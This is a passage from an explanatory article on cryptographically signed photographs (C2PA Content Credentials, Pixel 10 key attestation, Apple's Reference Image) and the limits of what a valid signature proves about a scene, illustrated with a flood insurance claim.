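# Device-signed photographs: what hardware attestation proves and what it cannot prove

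## What a signed photograph claims

A device-signed photograph is an image file that carries a digital signature made by the camera or phone that took it. The device keeps the signing key in its hardware, and anyone can check which kind of device produced the file and whether the file has changed since. This process is called signed capture. Leica, Sony and Nikon sell professional cameras that can do it, at roughly $5,000 to $9,000 according to Succinct's *Authenticity*. Phones have made it far more common. Google attaches a signed record to every photo from the Pixel 10's camera app, and Apple (2026) announced in September an optional iPhone 18 Pro mode that it says lets users "prove the authenticity of a photo".

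Suppose a householder sends her insurer a signed photo of brown water halfway up a row of front doors, as proof that a flood reached Mill Street on 3 March. The insurer checks the signature and finds it valid. How much the insurer has learned depends partly on what the phone did between capturing the image and signing it, and partly on things no signature can verify.

### From light to picture file

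A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, components that turn light into electrical charge, usually one for each pixel. A photodiode measures only how much light arrives, not its colour, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one, in a mosaic called the Bayer pattern. The sensor's output, called raw data, is a single number per pixel, for a single colour. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, then processes these numbers within milliseconds, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes.

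The chip subtracts the small reading that a sensor gives even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where less light lands. It then estimates each pixel's two missing colours from the pixels around it, a step called demosaicing, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photo are estimates. The chip also corrects for the tint of the light and adjusts the colours to the manufacturer's taste. Makers often give cameras sold in Asia and South America a slightly more vivid look. Tone mapping then reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 levels of brightness to the 256 to 1,024 levels that the finished image usually has. Finally, the chip compresses the picture, typically as a JPEG, and can save metadata with it, such as the capture time, GPS location and exposure setting.

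Phone camera apps usually record frames continuously, pick one near the moment the user presses the shutter, and merge neighbouring frames into it to reduce noise. Google's HDR+ method merges two to eight frames. Where the frames differ strongly, as they may with moving water, it relies more on the chosen frame.

None of this is deceptive, but it makes it hard for a manufacturer to decide what to sign. Raw data record what the sensor measured but can't be viewed as a picture. The finished file can be viewed, but it has passed through many software steps, and a signature added at the end is valid even if something went wrong along the way. According to *Apple Reference Image* (Apple, 2026), a technical account of Apple's new mode, earlier systems signed at the end, while Apple's signs the pixel data inside the sensor and processes them later.

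### Hashes, keys and manifests

Signing a photo starts with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a photo of any size into 256 bits, and changing one pixel gives an entirely different result. A digital signature is a value computed from that hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make it, according to the digital signature standard from NIST, the US standards agency.

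Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes a Canon prototype that follows this procedure closely. The camera's firmware hashes the pixels together with the metadata, signs the hash with a key that the factory put in that camera alone, and appends the signature to the JPEG. The insurer's software then recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. The check fails if even one bit of the signed data has changed.

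A public key is only a number, so the insurer also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement by an authority that the key belongs to a certain device, app or company. A certificate is of little use if a thief can copy the private key out of the phone, so makers keep the key in secure hardware, a chip or part of a chip that uses keys without releasing them. Examples are Google's Titan M2 and Apple's Secure Enclave. Other software on the phone can send the chip something to sign but cannot read the key. The hardware protects the key but not the data sent to the chip, and several of the attacks on signed photographs exploit this.

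Most signed photographs use an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft helped to found. The standard defines signed records of a file's origin and edits. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the term "manifest" for such a record, which users see as "Content Credentials". A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera used or the edits made. Some assertions are hashes that tie the manifest to that file. The camera signs a list of the assertions and embeds the whole record in the JPEG. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier ones, so a cropped photo can still carry its history.

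Software that checks a manifest tests whether the record is intact, whether it matches the file and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It does not check whether the assertions are true, as C2PA states in its explainer for general readers. A missing manifest does not indicate forgery either. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that a screenshot strips the record, as do some social media sites when a user uploads a file.

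Signing lets people check where a file came from, whereas detection tries to recognise AI images by their appearance. Detection has fared badly against recent image generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on an even mix of real photographs and images from 26 recent generators. Most scored near 50%, about chance, though the team's own detector, trained on a sample of the same collection, reached 88.5%. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 real photographs, and the best of 24 detection systems averaged 79% over the two classes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), 136 lay people correctly judged 64.8% of the kind of photos that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes. For weather and other environmental damage, the category closest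 to the Mill Street photo, they rejected 38.6% of the real photographs and accepted 27.6% of the generated ones. A detector gives a probability for any image, but each new generator can make it less accurate. Better generators do not weaken a signature check, which gives a yes or a no but works only on files that a device signed. Young and colleagues regard a signature on the original file as the only protection worth trusting for an honest householder whose insurer suspects a fake.

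### Seven claims

Someone who calls the flood photo authentic because its signature is valid may mean any of these things:

1. The file is unchanged since signing.
2. A genuine device's key signed it.
3. The pixels came from that device's sensor.
4. The sensor faced the scene itself, not a picture of it.
5. The time is right: the device took the photo when the file, or the person offering it, puts it.
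6. The place is right, in the same sense.
7. The description given of the scene is true. Here, a flood reached Mill Street.

(C2PA also uses "claim" as a technical term, for the signed data structure inside a manifest. The word has its everyday meaning here.)

Published definitions of authenticity cover different claims on this list. C2PA's specification defines it as a set of facts that cryptography can show to be free of tampering, which amounts to claim 1 and part of claim 2. Succinct defines an authentic photo as one that a camera genuinely captured, which covers claims 1 to 3. The glossary in Young and colleagues requires that a capture device recorded real-life scenes, people, places or objects, which leans towards claim 4. Apple promises a real photograph from a real iPhone sensor at a specific time, which covers claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 but leaves claim 4 open. None of these definitions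 covers claim 7, which the insurer's payout depends on.

A claim early in the list can also fail while the later ones hold. If the householder crops the photo before sending it, using a program that adds no manifest, the file no longer matches its signature, but the flood still happened. Starling Lab makes the same point about newsrooms, where editors routinely crop pictures and adjust exposure, and every such change alters the hash. An invalid signature is therefore a reason to ask for the original, but it doesn't disprove the flood. Insurers should worry about the opposite case, in which the early claims hold and a later one fails.

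A file can be unchanged since signing but signed with the wrong key. A fraudster could generate a picture of Mill Street under water, create a key pair on a laptop and sign the picture. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the key would have no certificate from a recognised authority. A more careful fraudster might obtain a certificate that appears to come from a well-known company, a risk that Young and colleagues include in their list of attacks. So cryptography alone can settle claim 1, but claim 2 also requires that nobody has copied the key out of a phone and that the authority checked whom it was certifying.

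A genuine phone's key can also sign pixels that its sensor never recorded. Apple's engineers describe two ways to do this. An attacker can feed false pixel data into the sensor's output connection, or take over the phone's operating system and replace the image before signing. The insurer then receives a generated image of a flood with a valid signature from a real phone. Checking the signature cannot expose the fake, because an uncompromised phone would have signed those pixels in the same way. Claim 3 therefore depends on how well the manufacturer protected the path from the sensor to the key. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that capture devices need secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside their hardware.

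Even when a phone is secure, a fraudster can open a picture of a flood on a large monitor and photograph the monitor. Cryptography and device security cannot detect this trick, called recapture, because the phone correctly signs what its sensor recorded. A phone that measures distances has a better chance, since it could distinguish a flat monitor from a real street. Apple runs a fraud analysis on the raw sensor data, but Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, observes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the analysis looks for recapture. Gregory's human rights group, WITNESS, has worked on trustworthy capture tools for about fifteen years, and he adds that capture apps have screened for recapture for a while.

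For claim 5, suppose the water in Mill Street was real and came on 1 March, but the householder's policy began on 2 March. She set her phone's clock two days ahead before taking the photo. If the phone relies on its own clock, it signs the date of 3 March along with the pixels. The signature prevents anyone from altering that date later, but it cannot show that the date was wrong from the start. An AI detector would not help either, because the image is not AI-generated. Yu and colleagues make the related point that a genuine photograph with the wrong date can support a false story. Cryptography can still help to check claim 5 if the time comes from somebody else's clock. Apple considers the phone's own time inadequate and places each capture between two times signed by its timestamp service. Without such a service, the insurer must rely on corroboration, perhaps from a neighbour's photos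 or the river authority's records.

A photograph may have the right date but show the wrong street, for example if the river burst its banks in the next town on 3 March and the householder drove there and photographed a terrace much like her own. Starling Lab's Canon work put GPS coordinates into the signed metadata, which gives the insurer a location to start from, but the signature does not prove that the coordinates are correct. Apple's system, as Gregory describes it, does not rely on location because of concerns about accuracy and privacy. Claim 6 therefore has no technical support for a photo from that system, and the insurer has to compare the doorways, house numbers and kerbs with the real Mill Street.

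Suppose, last, that the photo does show Mill Street under water on 3 March, and that the water came from a burst main. Every claim up to and including claim 6 holds, but the river did not flood. Yu and colleagues include a case, reported by Dazhong News, in which a photograph edited to remove two parked vehicles served as evidence that someone had cleared a fire hazard. Signed capture would be good at stopping this fraud, because the edit would break the signature. It would not stop someone from moving the vehicles, taking an unedited photograph of the empty space and driving them back. The evidence for claim 7 is testimony and corroboration: what the householder tells the insurer about the source of the water, what the neighbours saw, and whether the water company logged a burst pipe that morning.

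## Signing a photo after the camera has processed it

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support C2PA, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Nikon and Canon have also adopted the standard, and Google built it into the Pixel 10 in 2025. These makers protect their keys in different ways, and Sony's cameras can also record depth data, but each device reads the sensor, uses software to turn the readings into a finished picture, and only then hashes and signs it.

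Suppose the householder photographed the flood on Mill Street with a Pixel 10. Once the image processor has finished, the camera app has an ordinary JPEG. The app must then attach a record that matches only that file.

### Attaching the record to the file

C2PA links a manifest to its file with a "hard binding", which is one or more hashes of the file's bytes. Version 2.3 of the technical specification, from December 2025, requires exactly one hard binding assertion in every ordinary manifest. For JPEGs, which are made up of labelled segments, C2PA recommends listing the segments with their hashes rather than hashing one long run of bytes.

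In a JPEG, the C2PA manifest sits in front of the image data, so it is part of the file whose hash it contains. Its length also depends on the signature, which the software can't compute until everything else is in place. C2PA therefore leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the hash and, where positions in the file matter, has the software write the manifest in two passes. The software first inserts a dummy signature padded with zeros (C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes of them) and works out where everything falls in the file. Then it fills in the true positions and hashes, adds the real signature, and trims the padding so that the manifest keeps its length.

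C2PA calls the omitted bytes an exclusion range, and a maker can put more than the manifest there. Leaving out GPS coordinates, for example, lets the owner delete them later without breaking the signature. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the coordinates in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, which keeps its GPS data in an exclusion range. Proofmode Verify, a C2PA-certified checking tool, displayed the false position without flagging the change. The hash does cover the pixels, so nobody could raise the water line on the householder's photo without breaking the signature, but anyone who handled the file could change its recorded location from another town to Mill Street.

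The app also adds the other assertions, which C2PA sorts into "created" and "gathered". Created assertions are the signer's own statements. Gathered ones come from elsewhere, such as a description typed by a person. If the householder adds the caption "River flood, Mill Street", the signature protects those words against alteration, but the signer doesn't vouch for them. C2PA treats ordinary photo metadata the same way. Even if the hash covers a GPS position, the signer is not responsible for its accuracy unless the software has copied it into a created assertion.

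The app then hashes every assertion, puts the hashes into one list and has the secure hardware sign the list. If a pixel changes, the image no longer matches the hash in the binding. If an assertion changes, it no longer matches its hash in the list, and if the list changes, it no longer matches the signature. One signature over a short list can therefore protect a file of many megabytes.

A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. C2PA therefore encourages makers to add a timestamp token over the signature, to show that the device signed while the certificate was still valid. The Pixel 10 can make this token offline. Golaszewski and colleagues give the example of an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, which passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An insurer who may have to defend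 a decision two years later would do well to save the validation result with the photo.

### The Pixel 10's keys

Canon's prototype carried one key, installed at the factory. DigiCert, which sells certificates, describes a similar arrangement for camera makers in its manual *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*. The private key and its certificate stay on the camera, which signs without contacting a server. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the more elaborate method Google uses on the Pixel 10.

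The phone's Titan M2 security chip generates a key pair when the camera app requests one through StrongBox, the part of Android that manages keys in a separate security chip. The Titan M2 is certified at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of attack testing in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

The public key still needs a certificate, and Google's certificate authority issues one only after receiving a key attestation, a signed report from the phone's secure hardware. The report shows that the Titan M2 created the key and that the phone started up into a genuine, certified version of Android. Each stage of the start-up measures the next, from the processor up to Android, so altered system software should show up in the report. The report also gives the dates of the latest security patches to the operating system, start-up software and firmware, and identifies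 the app that requested the key, so a fake camera app can't be mistaken for Google's.

The phone uses each key to sign only one photo. Lynch and Hanna explain this as a privacy measure. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, anyone could compare the keys and connect a picture that someone posted under her own name with one she posted anonymously. For the same reason, Google issues certificates without asking for a user account, and its certificate authority does not log IP addresses.

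As a result, if the householder sends five flood photos from a Pixel 10, the insurer can tell only that each came from some Pixel 10, whereas a camera with one factory key would let it tell that all five came from the same camera. The design also makes it harder to clean up after an attack. If Google can't link the photos from one handset, it can't find and revoke that handset's earlier photos when it learns that someone had broken into the phone.

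### Assurance levels

The certificate on the householder's photo also includes an assurance level, written into it by the authority that issued it. Products that sign receive these levels through C2PA's Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025 and certifies products that create manifests, products that check them, and the authorities that issue certificates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes the level as the degree of confidence that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. An individual handset may get a lower level than the best its model can reach.

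The program launched with two levels, though its planners had four in mind in May 2025, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Applicants for either level have to document how their product generates and stores keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. Level 1 is more flexible, and the certificates DigiCert offers camera makers are at this level. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware protection, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* by the certificate company SSL.com. Lynch and Hanna add that a Level 2 applicant needs hardware-based evidence that is hard to forge, which Android developers can provide with key attestation. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Google is working with C2PA on further levels that would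 extend protection deeper into the hardware, which suggests that at Level 2 software still handles part of the process between sensor and signature.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's certification relies largely on what applicants report about themselves, without examining the source code or how the product works, and that C2PA sets no security requirements for checking tools. This criticism applies less to the Pixel's keys, because a phone has to produce a fresh hardware report before it gets a certificate. But the report identifies the camera app without testing whether the app works correctly, so the insurer has to rely on Google's assurance and C2PA's certification for that.

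### Checking the certificate against the trust list

The insurer can now open the photo in a checking tool, such as the free Verify site that C2PA recommends. If the hashes and signature are valid, the tool then checks whether the authority that issued the certificate is on the C2PA Trust List.

C2PA has two passing results, "Valid" and "Trusted". "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the record or the picture, though the signer may not be on the Trust List. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. The fraudster who signs a generated picture of a flood with a key made on a laptop can get a "Valid" result. An insurer who accepts the picture because it is "Valid" has checked claim 1 but not claim 2.

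Checking a photo from an older camera can produce a third kind of result. C2PA ran an interim list for early products and froze it on 1 January 2026. A photo signed while the camera's interim certificate was in force still counts as valid under the older rules, but C2PA encourages tools to distinguish it from a photo signed under the official list. The householder's neighbour could therefore send in an honest photo from a two-year-old camera and get a more guarded result than the householder does.

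Since version 2.0, from January 2024, the signer in C2PA's trust model has been a piece of hardware or software, no longer a person or an organisation. A "Trusted" flood photo therefore identifies Google's camera app on a phone that passed the checks, not the householder. People can add their identity through C2PA extensions, though C2PA warns them about the loss of privacy. The insurer still has to judge whether the assertions are true, using the signer's identity as one piece of evidence. A valid manifest may also omit part of the photo's history. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that checking such records cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

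On a Pixel, trusting the signer's identity means trusting Google. Google makes the phone, writes the camera app, runs the authority that certifies the app's keys, and has a seat on the steering committee that governs the Conformance Program. The signatures in the chain are therefore not independent evidence, though this need not worry an insurer who considers Google careful and has no dispute with it.

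A certificate can also become untrustworthy after the authority has issued it. C2PA doesn't require checking tools to look for revoked certificates. A tool that does look has to query the issuer about the certificate, because the standard forbids downloadable lists of revoked ones. C2PA forbids them for privacy reasons, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists would protect privacy better. Nikon revoked the certificate of a Z6 III in November 2025, after a photographer had got the camera to sign an AI image. Golaszewski's team found that months later Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another certified tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the team's proposals, but the team found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining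 concerns.

### Cropping, editing and uploading

Suppose the householder crops the photo in Google Photos to remove a neighbour's face before she sends it. Google Photos supports the standard, so it adds its own manifest, which records the edit and contains a hash of the cropped picture. The phone's manifest stays in the file as the history of an "ingredient", C2PA's word for a file that went into making another. Only the newest manifest has hashes that match the cropped file.

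The insurer can still verify the phone's signature on the old manifest, but can't verify that the manifest belonged to this picture, because the full original is no longer there to hash. C2PA therefore has the editing program check the original when the user imports it and record the result in the new manifest. For a cropped photo, the insurer relies on the editing program to establish that the original had a valid signature and that it was only cropped. C2PA's example of a camera manifest also includes a thumbnail of the picture, which the camera's signature covers. If the phone included a thumbnail and nobody has removed it, the insurer can compare it with the cropped photo by eye.

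C2PA lets an editing program remove some assertions from an earlier manifest, a step called redaction. A human rights group might use redaction to hide who filmed an incident. The program must note which assertion it removed, and it may never remove the record of edits or the hashes that tie a manifest to its content. If the pixels stay the same, the program records the redaction in an "update manifest", which needs no new hash of the picture.

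Many programs don't support the standard. If the householder crops the photo in one of these and then opens the result in a program that does, the second program can add a new signature. C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly attests to the earlier crop as well, so people can still trust the file if they trust that signer. This is reasonable when the signer is a newspaper that has looked at the picture and has a reputation to protect. It gives an insurer very little assurance when the signer is a consumer editing app with no record of what happened to the file before.

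Most forms of upload remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, though LinkedIn and YouTube are among the platforms that display Content Credentials. C2PA has "durable credentials" for files that have lost their manifest. The maker keeps a copy of the manifest in an online store and links the picture to it with either an invisible watermark in the pixels or a fingerprint, a number computed from how the picture looks that changes little when the file is compressed again. If the flood photo reaches the insurer through a messaging app, software might use the watermark or fingerprint to find the phone's manifest.

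Matching by watermark or fingerprint is less exact than matching by hash. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or forge watermarks and that fingerprint matching is probabilistic. A recovered manifest is good evidence that a phone signed a photo very like this one, but it can't show that nobody retouched the doorsteps after signing. It is mainly useful to the insurer for finding the original or as a warning, since *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* notes that a mismatch between a picture and its signed history gives a reviewer a concrete reason to investigate.

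Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the editing program. Such a proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. The householder's software would use the original photo to compute a proof that the photo has a valid signature from a certified phone and that cropping it gives exactly the picture the insurer received. The insurer would check the proof against the cropped picture and the phone's certificate. It wouldn't matter who wrote the software, because a program that had also raised the water line could not produce a proof that passes. The original would never leave the householder's hands, so the neighbour's face would stay private.

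To prove that a photo has undergone only permitted edits, somebody has to express each edit as exact arithmetic, and hashing a photo of many megapixels inside such a proof takes a great deal of computation. The proof also doesn't correct anything wrong with the original. If the phone signed false pixels, the proof would still correctly show that the crop came from them. A permitted edit can also mislead, because a crop that can remove a neighbour's face can also remove a burst water main.

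### From the device's key to its sensor

If the insurer has the original file, the result is "Trusted", and the certificate shows Level 2, then a genuine Pixel 10's key signed the photo and claim 2 holds. Claim 3, that the pixels came from the phone's sensor, also requires several parts to work correctly.

| Part | What it has to do | Evidence on a Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and its connection to the processor | Deliver readings of the light that reached it | None in the key attestation as Google describes it |
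| Image signal processor | Make the picture from those readings and no others | Patch date of the phone's firmware |
| Android and the camera drivers | Pass the picture on without replacing it | Verified start-up and patch date |
| Camera app | Hash that picture and write accurate assertions | Identity of the app |
| Titan M2 | Keep the private key secret | Key attestation and the chip's certification |
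| Google's certificate authority | Issue certificates only after a good attestation | Place on the C2PA Trust List |

The evidence gets stronger from the top of the table to the bottom. The Titan M2 signs a list that the camera app prepares and never handles the picture itself, so an attacker who controls Android can have it sign a list that describes a generated image.

Key attestation makes such an attack harder because phones with altered system software cannot get certificates. But it describes the phone when it made the key, not when it later took the photo. A recent patch date rules out flaws that Google had fixed by then, but not those it had yet to discover. Lynch and Hanna write that the security of any claim is "fundamentally dependent on the integrity of the application ...". On a dedicated camera, the maker's firmware does the work of Android and the camera app. If the camera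 relies on a factory key alone, the insurer gets no fresh report on the state of that firmware.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a design that would supply evidence for the upper rows of the table. It compares a manifest made by ordinary software to a device's own log of events. Under the proposal, the manifest would also contain signed evidence that the image came from an authenticated sensor, travelled along a protected hardware path and was processed in a secure enclave. The insurer would then no longer need to trust the phone's ordinary software, but would still need to trust the company that built the hardware.

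## Signing pixel data inside the image sensor

The Pixel 10 offers the least evidence about the connection that carries readings from the sensor to the processor. A fraudster who opened the phone could attach a circuit there and feed in readings computed from a generated picture of Mill Street under water. The circuit changes no software, so the phone could still pass key attestation and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* describes the same weakness in the C2PA cameras from Leica and Sony, and repeats Fast Company's assessment that the attack would be hard but possible.

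Taking over the operating system instead requires no work on the hardware, and code written for one such attack may work on every phone with the same flaw.

If the sensor signs its own readings, neither attack works, because any later change breaks the signature. But the raw readings must still be turned into a viewable picture, and whoever does that could raise the water line. Apple therefore rejects both signing the raw data alone and signing at the end. In its system, Apple Reference Image, the iPhone 18 Pro makes a signed "digital negative", and Apple's servers develop it into a picture using software that outsiders can inspect.

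### Making the digital negative

Each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line and never releases the private key, according to Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch. Apple certifies only the public key. Nobody can steal the private key from a factory database, because no copy exists outside the sensor.

The Secure Enclave, the iPhone's secure hardware, has its own key, and Apple records the link between this key and the sensor's key during manufacture. Apple's servers can later use this record to confirm that both signatures on a photo came from the same handset. Photos from a sensor moved into another phone would fail this check, even if an attacker had compromised that phone's Secure Enclave.

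Suppose now that the householder has an iPhone 18 Pro. She turns on Reference Image in the Camera settings and picks the new mode in the Camera app. The sensor then restarts. Image sensors run small programs called firmware, and a secure start-up is meant to ensure that only approved firmware runs. In reference mode the firmware can't modify the pixel data, and the sensor does no demosaicing, tone mapping or compression. Immediately after capture, it signs the readings together with its own metadata and a recent timestamp token that sets the earliest possible time for the photo.

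The signed readings still travel along the same kind of connection and through the phone's operating system. A fraudster who controls either can destroy the photo, but he can't change it without invalidating the sensor's signature. To produce a false photo with a valid signature, he would have to attack the sensor chip or put something false in front of the lens.

The Secure Enclave signs a few values that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom, exposure and focal length. Gregory points out that zoom and exposure come from software, so the Secure Enclave has the same limitation here as the Titan M2 has on a Pixel: it can sign a false value that the software supplies. The damage is smaller because Apple designed the system so that these values cannot alter the pixels. A false zoom setting might crop a burst water main out of the final picture, but the householder could also leave it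 out by pointing the phone slightly to one side.

The phone saves the result in DNG, a common format for raw photos, and links it to the ordinary picture taken at the same moment. She can edit the ordinary picture as she likes. She can keep the negative on the phone indefinitely or send it to somebody undeveloped. A reader's comment on *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's warning that an undeveloped photo may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, whatever the zoom setting. If she had zoomed in to keep a neighbour's face out of the picture, the negative could still show it.

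### Developing it in Private Cloud Compute

The phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple built for AI requests too demanding for a phone, where it is turned into a picture. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the aim of processing user data only briefly, or under random identifiers that hide whose data it is. Apple states that even its own staff cannot see the data on these servers. Processing photographs there moves the work off the phone, where an attacker might control the software.

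The upload happens only if the householder asks for it. The servers first check the signatures from the sensor and the Secure Enclave and confirm that both parts belong to the same iPhone. They also confirm that approved software handled the image, according to *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (Jacobs, 2026). A neural network then scores whether the raw data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. Finally, the servers do the demosaicing, tone mapping and compression that the sensor skipped, and produce a JPEG. The Swiss site macprime expects the results to look duller than ordinary iPhone photos.

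Apple's signing service signs the JPEG with both RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, so a forger would have to break both. The security of RSA-3072 depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, which a large enough quantum computer could do. ML-DSA-87 depends on a different mathematical problem that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. The ML-DSA-87 signature matters little for an insurance claim that closes within a year, but a photograph of a war crime may have to convince a court decades later, when a forger might have a quantum computer that can forge RSA signatures.

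The Photos app shows the finished reference image beside the ordinary photo. If the householder erases an open drain cover from the ordinary photo, the cover remains in the reference image, so an insurer who has both can see what she changed. But the reference image can't be edited. In a C2PA editing program, she could crop out the neighbour's face and keep a signed history of the crop. Any crop of a reference image breaks Apple's signature, so she has to frame the picture properly when she takes it.

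After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and permanently erases it after 30 days unless she recovers it. It is worth recovering if she expects a dispute, because it carries the sensor's own signature, while the reference image carries only Apple's. Once the negative is erased, the insurer's evidence that a sensor recorded the flood is Apple's assurance that its servers checked the negative.

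### Inspecting the software that develops the photo

Apple could in principle alter a picture during development, or develop it badly, and the final signature would still be valid. Apple therefore required that outsiders be able to verify every step from raw pixels to finished picture. It argues that experts can do this by examining the processing software. Apple also enters each production version of Private Cloud Compute in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can quietly change an earlier entry. To run a version that added water to photographs, Apple would have to either log it, where a researcher might find it, or run it outside the log.

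Apple's phones are supposed to prevent the second possibility. According to SecurityWeek, the source code Apple has published includes Thimble, the component that enforces transparency on the device, and CloudAttestation, which checks that a server's report about itself is valid. Researchers can also download releases, start them in a virtual machine on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) went beyond what Apple offers by reverse-engineering the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs on mobile devices and opening its private interfaces to send their own queries. They studied AI requests and Apple's privacy promises, but the same approach could test what a phone does before it uploads a negative.

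flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple provides no reproducible build. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the program that runs on the servers. Without one, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the two correspond. The post is about servers in Google's cloud, where Apple runs its most capable AI model, and not about photographs. If the objection applies to the photo software as well, researchers would have to study the compiled program, which takes longer than reading source code and makes a hidden fault easier to miss. They could still do it, so the objection weakens Apple's promise without emptying it.

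The householder has a simpler check if she has kept the negative. Other companies' programs can develop DNG files, so an expert should be able to process hers independently and see whether the water reaches the same doorstep as in Apple's version. The colours would differ, since each program estimates them in its own way, but a change to the scene would stand out.

### Scoring whether the raw data look physically right

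Signature checks would not catch an attacker who extracted a key from a sensor, because anything signed with that key would pass. As a second defence, Apple uses a neural network that examines each photo's raw data and gives the photo a confidence score for how well the data match the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors.

To convert a generated picture into convincing raw data, a forger has to reproduce the characteristics of a real sensor as well as a plausible scene. Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reach a photodiode varies at random by about the square root of the average. In a bright patch of sky where photodiodes collect 10,000 photons on average, readings typically vary by about 100, or 1%. In a dark doorway that averages 100 photons, they vary by about 10, or 10%. Each photodiode is also slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, and this pattern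 stays much the same from one photo to the next.

Apple doesn't reveal which characteristics the network uses. Gregory considers this defensible, because publishing them would help attackers evade the network. But the secrecy means that one part of the process doesn't meet Apple's own standard of public verification. The network doesn't change the pixels, so it can't add false content to a photograph, but outsiders can't measure how often it gives a genuine photograph a low score.

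A single score is a probability, so Apple also tracks each sensor's scores over time. If a series of photos from one camera drifts too far from what the hardware should produce, Apple can revoke all the images from that sensor. This can catch a forger whose individual photos each look just plausible enough. It might also flag a sensor with an unusual fault, which would leave the householder with a genuine photo of a flood but no valid signature.

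The network would detect injected data more easily than a photograph of a monitor, because light from a monitor reaches the sensor with the same random variation as light from a street. Gregory observed that Apple has not said whether the analysis looks for recapture at all.

### Keeping photos unlinkable

Apple criticises existing systems for tying a photo to a public identity, which could endanger photographers in war zones. It requires that outside observers be unable to tell whether two reference images came from the same device. The sensor's signature and the phone's identity stay in the negative, and every reference image carries the same Apple signature. The phone requests timestamps through Oblivious HTTP, which hides its IP address from the timestamp service.

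In its paper, Apple describes avoiding "even implicit public association" between photos from one sensor. The security writer Schneier quotes this passage, but in the same post he writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Chris Boyle pointed out the contradiction in the comments. He also mentioned the check that a sensor and a Secure Enclave belong to the same phone, which is perhaps the source of the mistake. Schneier's statement is closer to the truth for undeveloped negatives, since two negatives with the same serial number came from the same phone.

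Apple's criticism of its competitors doesn't apply to the Pixel 10, whose single-use keys already give similar protection. Unlike Google, Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which photo. Its revocation service holds this record but never receives the images. The record lets Apple withdraw all the photos from a hacked phone, which Google can't do, but photographers have to trust Apple to keep it private. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises online discussions in which developers raised this dependence on Apple's cloud.

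Cryptography also can't hide identifying information in the pixels. Forensic examiners have long matched photos to cameras by each sensor's fixed pattern of more and less sensitive photodiodes. Lightly processed photos may preserve more of that pattern than ordinary phone photos do. Unless Apple's development step suppresses it, someone with enough reference images from one phone might be able to link other photos to it without any key.

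### Who can take and check one

Reference mode works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and owners must turn it on. It was not yet available in the European Union on 13 October 2026, according to the Dutch site Appletips.

Viewing a reference image requires an Apple device with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27. According to Gregory, Apple has promised viewing software from other companies. Until then, an insurer whose staff work on Windows computers needs one of these devices to check the photo. Anyone with a web browser can check a C2PA-signed photo on C2PA's Verify site.

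### A research chip without a company in the middle

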